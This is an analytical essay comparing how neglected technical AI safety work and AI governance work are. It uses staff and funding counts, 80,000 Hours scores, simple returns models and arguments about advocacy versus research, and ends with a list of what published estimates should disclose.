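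Adding the illustrative $90 million for safety staff at four AI companies would raise technical spending to $328 million and its ratio to governance spending to 3.1. Companies also pay for policy work, but Michael Dickens, who reviewed AI risk advocacy for the research group Rethink Priorities, says they mostly use it to oppose safety regulation. Adding that money to the governance total would make the field look less neglected by counting the work of its opponents.

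The last two rows show comparisons to avoid. Green-Lowe's 56 US advocates should be compared with the 202.5 US governance researchers he counted by the same rules, rather than with technical staff worldwide. The benchmark row compares one field with a finished scientific project and the other with a think tank's recommendation for a single agency.

It would also be a mistake to treat the rows as votes, because most of them reuse the same list of staff.

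### Scores on the 80,000 Hours scale

On the 80,000 Hours crowdedness scale, where a higher score means a more neglected field, governance leads on both staff and money.

| | Technical | Governance | Governance's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | 6.4 | 6.6 | 0.2 |
| Money, low governance share | 5.1 | 6.6 | 1.5 |
| Money, middle estimate | 5.2 | 5.9 | 0.7 |
| Money, high governance share | 5.4 | 5.6 | 0.2 |

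Because the lowest score counts, only spending affects the result. Counting company safety teams could bring technical spending to $300 million or more. A field with $300 million in spending scores 5.0 even if it employs only 600 people.

Active supporters could change this, since they mostly help governance. One million would give a score of 6.0, and money would still determine the result. Two million would give a score of 5.4 and cut governance's lead on the middle estimate to less than 0.2 points.

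All these leads are far below the four-point gap that 80,000 Hours looks for before it trusts a ranking. A difference in tractability too small for anyone to estimate reliably could also cancel them. If doubling governance work would solve 1% of the problem and doubling technical work would solve 2.2%, governance scores 4.0 for tractability and technical work scores 4.7, which is enough to cancel the 0.7-point lead.

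For someone choosing a job, personal fit matters more than these measurement choices. 80,000 Hours gives two points for a reasonable fit and four for the potential to become a world leader in the field. A student who would be exceptional at drafting laws and reasonable at machine learning gains two points by choosing governance, compared with 0.2 points from the staff counts.

### When a reversal should change a decision

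Reclassifying the UK institute from one field to the other reverses their order, even though nobody changes jobs. Suppose one more person would solve the same small share of the problem, v, in either field. A 1% increase means 7.04 people in technical work and 5.9 in governance if the institute counts as technical, or 5.54 and 7.4 if it counts as governance. If an analyst re-estimates tractability after the change, one more person still solves v in both fields, so the reversal disappears.

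The reversal remains if she assumes that the two fields are equally tractable under either rule. She will then rate a governance recruit 19% more valuable than a technical one if the institute is counted as technical work, and a technical recruit 34% more valuable than a governance one if it is counted as governance. This reversal is a mistake and shouldn't affect anyone's decision.

Dickens makes a similar assumption when he compares AI safety with making advanced AI go well for animals. He suggests a 20% chance that AI that is safe for humans would still be bad for animals, and notes that work on this gets much less than 20% of AI safety's funding. He reasons that cost-effectiveness "maybe scales with the inverse of the amount invested", and concludes that the animal work does more good per extra dollar. This follows only if the same percentage increase in funding would achieve about as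 much in both causes.

A change in the count can matter for a large donation even after the analyst has corrected her estimate for the next dollar. If returns are logarithmic in the counted pool R, and the next $1 million does v units of good, then a donation of x does:

good done = v × R × ln(1 + x/R)

Suppose v is 1 for technical work and 1.25 for governance, and a donor has $100 million. The $500 million in the table is an invented total for technical work, including work by company teams.

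| | Counted pool | Value of the next $1 million | Good done by $100 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical, philanthropy only | $238 million | 1 | 83 |
| Technical, with company teams | $500 million | 1 | 91 |
| Governance | $107 million | 1.25 | 88 |

Governance is the better choice for a $1 million donation whether the analyst counts only philanthropy or also includes company teams. For $100 million, governance is better if she counts only philanthropy, but technical work is better if she includes company teams. This is because $100 million increases the smaller pool by 42% and the larger one by 20%, so returns fall more slowly in the larger pool.

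The donor therefore needs to know whether company teams are already doing the projects she would fund. Their spending belongs in the pool if they have already run the experiments a nonprofit is proposing, but probably doesn't if they are mostly training chatbots to refuse requests while she plans to fund theorists.

A new count can also reveal that other people have taken the best opportunities. Suppose an analyst counts 604 technical and 500 governance staff, and assumes logarithmic returns with the same k in both fields. One more person in governance is worth k/500, or 21% more than one in technical work. Then she discovers 300 officials who are already drafting the rules that the next governance recruit would have drafted. That recruit is now worth k/800, while a technical recruit is still worth k/604, or 32% more.

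This reversal should change her decision, because she has learned something about the work itself. If the 300 officials had been promoting robotics companies, the rules would still need drafting and the next recruit would be as useful as before. A good test is whether the new count changes what a recruit would do in her first year.

### The case for governance, or for its advocates

Dickens chose to look for projects in policy advocacy instead of technical research mainly because he thought advocacy was "much more neglected". He argues that companies and philanthropists both spend a lot on technical safety, and that many grantmakers are already looking for neglected technical ideas. He also thinks research is most useful if advanced AI is a long way off, since it might take 10 to 20 years to build a consensus on policy. But he says he did not seriously try to estimate how much work goes into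 each field, and that he has no background in policy.

In its summary of his report, Rethink Priorities says that, by quick estimates, implementation work such as drafting rules and persuading officials to adopt them receives less than 10% as much funding as all research.

This seems about right. Advocates make up 22% of the people in Green-Lowe's US count. If they also receive 22% of the middle estimate for governance money, they get about $23 million, or 7% of the $322 million for technical and governance research combined. The other splits give 3% and 11%. This is only a rough check, because it assumes that advocates cost as much as researchers and that the US is typical.

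*The current bottleneck is political will, not research*, a 2026 post, argues that an additional unit of effort does more good through advocacy than through research. Its author runs a think tank that does this kind of advocacy and tells readers to discount his view accordingly. He suggests that US governance should have at least as many advocates as researchers. In Green-Lowe's count, reaching a one-to-one ratio would mean moving about 73 of the 202.5 researchers into advocacy.

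The post's best evidence is that companies don't use the safety practices they already know about. When the group SaferAI rated companies' risk management, Anthropic scored highest, at 35%. A company that adopted the best practice found at any of its competitors would score 59%. So making a company adopt known practices could improve its risk management a lot without any new research. A commenter doubted that current best practices would be enough, and the author agreed that they might not be for superintelligence.

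The table supports a modest version of this position. Governance gets less philanthropic money than technical work under all three splits, though possibly only slightly. The shortage of advocates relative to governance researchers is better established, because Green-Lowe counted both groups in the same country using the same rules.

Neither shortage is evidence that advocacy is tractable. Dickens points out that California's legislature passed SB 1047 and that it failed only because of a veto, which he takes as a sign that a win isn't far off. He also admits that some people he respects believe advocacy backfires by default, and that he doesn't understand why they think so.

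### The case for technical work

People who put technical work first often base their case on its importance rather than on staff counts. A law can delay a dangerous system but can't make it safe, so if anyone is ever going to build very advanced AI, somebody has to work out how to control it. This could be a good reason to do technical work even if the field were crowded.

Perhaps the strongest recent evidence about what additional funding would achieve comes from Coefficient Giving, which expects to commit over $1 billion in 2026 to technical safety, security and field-building and says it is finding many opportunities it is excited about. Most of the grants over $20 million it has ever made for global catastrophic risks date from this year, yet it still turns down many good proposals. If good technical projects were running out, it would probably have had to slow its grantmaking or lower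 its standards.

However, Coefficient doesn't claim that technical work is more neglected than governance. It recently hired Caleb Watney to lead its AI policy work in Washington, which suggests it sees room for more of both.

Its spending also makes technical work less neglected. If technical safety got the same 45% share of the $1 billion as it got of Coefficient's smaller total in 2025, it would receive $450 million instead of $157 million. If other funders gave as much as before, total philanthropic funding for technical work would rise from $238 million to about $530 million. Governance funding would have to grow from $107 million to about $240 million to keep the ratio of technical to governance funding at 2.2.

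Another argument is based on the number of people making AI more capable for each safety researcher. A commenter on McAleese's post estimated that the capabilities field was growing by 30–40% a year, compared with 21% for technical safety staff. At those rates, the number of capabilities researchers per safety researcher would double in roughly five to ten years. This may be a good reason to train more safety researchers, but it doesn't show whether governance needs people even more.

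Technical work also looks scarce when analysts count only one part of it, such as AI control, where McAleese listed 11 people. A fair comparison would use a similarly small part of governance, such as drafting rules on how companies contain their own agents.

In the table, technical work looks more neglected than governance work in only two cases, the projection for 2030 and the count that treats the UK institute as governance. The projection depends on uncertain growth rates, and reclassifying the institute's evaluators doesn't change what the next recruit could do.

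### The case that each field needs the other

Safety testing does little good unless someone has designed a test that works and the law requires companies to use it. In the talk *Sociotechnical AI safety*, David Krueger argued that technical researchers should do a lot more work that supports governance. He pointed out that scientists have agreed about climate change for roughly 40 years, with disappointing results.

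A simple model shows what follows if the two kinds of work are useless without each other. Let T be the number of technical staff, G the number of governance staff, and r the number of technical people needed for each person in governance. Progress is then limited by whichever field runs short:

progress = min(T/r, G)

With 604 technical and 500 governance staff, the formula gives the smaller of 604 and 500 when r = 1, so governance is the bottleneck and another technical researcher adds nothing. When r = 2, it gives the smaller of 302 and 500, so technical work is the bottleneck and 198 of the governance staff have nothing useful to do. The bottleneck switches when r is about 1.2. Nobody knows what r is, and it probably differs between a rule on reporting incidents and a treaty that depends on new monitoring hardware.

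That model is too extreme, because a good researcher can still achieve something without a lobbyist. A gentler version is:

progress = √(T × G)

In this version, one more person in governance adds T/G, or 1.2, times as much as one more technical researcher. The neglectedness formula gives the same ranking when tractability is equal, so mutual benefit between the fields doesn't by itself change the ranking based on headcount. About 104 more people in governance would make the two fields the same size. Beyond that, one more technical researcher would add more than one more person in governance.

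Under the gentler model, doubling the governance staff would also make the next technical researcher 41% more useful, whereas it would have no effect on the researcher's usefulness if the two fields were independent.

SaferAI's ratings fit the idea that the bottleneck can move. Raising a score from 35% to 59% mainly requires someone to make companies adopt practices their competitors already use. Scoring above 59% would require practices that no rated company uses yet, some of which might need new research.

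Ryan Greenblatt, the chief scientist at Redwood Research, has estimated how much political will could reduce the risk of an AI takeover. The discussion of *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* gives his current estimates of that risk as about 45% with roughly today's level of effort and 19% with a strong international agreement and a slowdown. The post explains that part of the benefit comes from buying time to apply technical safety work. An agreement would be worth less if there were little such work to apply.

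80,000 Hours recommends that large groups think in terms of a portfolio, working out how many people each area ideally needs and then which way the present allocation should move. Each person can then consider what she is better at than others in the group. A funder that supports hundreds of people should do the same, since moving all of them into the field that looks more neglected today could leave the other short of people.

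### What an estimate should disclose

Two estimates are comparable only if a reader can tell where they differ. Anyone publishing a count should state:

- **The date.** The Survival and Flourishing Fund revised the total for its main 2026 round from $64.58 million to $63.13 million within about two weeks of announcing it, according to Manifund.
- **Which causes, countries and payers it covers.** Manifund notes that Longview directed over $75 million in 2025 across all its causes, but gives over $60 million for AI safety.
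- **The inclusion rule.** It should say where evaluators, security staff, field-builders and public officials went, and apply the same rule to both fields.
- **The unit.** Readers need to know whether the figures are people or full-time equivalents, new awards or annual spending, and cash or donated compute.
- **The underlying list.** If privacy prevents publication, as with Green-Lowe's list, subtotals for each type of organisation would still let readers reclassify them.
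- **The range, and which assumptions produce each end of it.**
- **How the analyst estimated tractability, if she goes on to rank the fields.** She should use the same count for both factors.

Readers who disagree with how McAleese's estimate classifies METR can move its 31 people to another category and recalculate the totals. The summary of Dickens's report gives no source or method for its "less than 10%" figure, so readers can only judge whether it is plausible.

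A usable entry for philanthropic money would give new awards by funders worldwide in 2025 as $203–274 million for technical work and $50–165 million for governance. It would also explain where the ranges come from and list what the totals leave out, including company and government spending and Coefficient's $194 million in grants for security and field-building.
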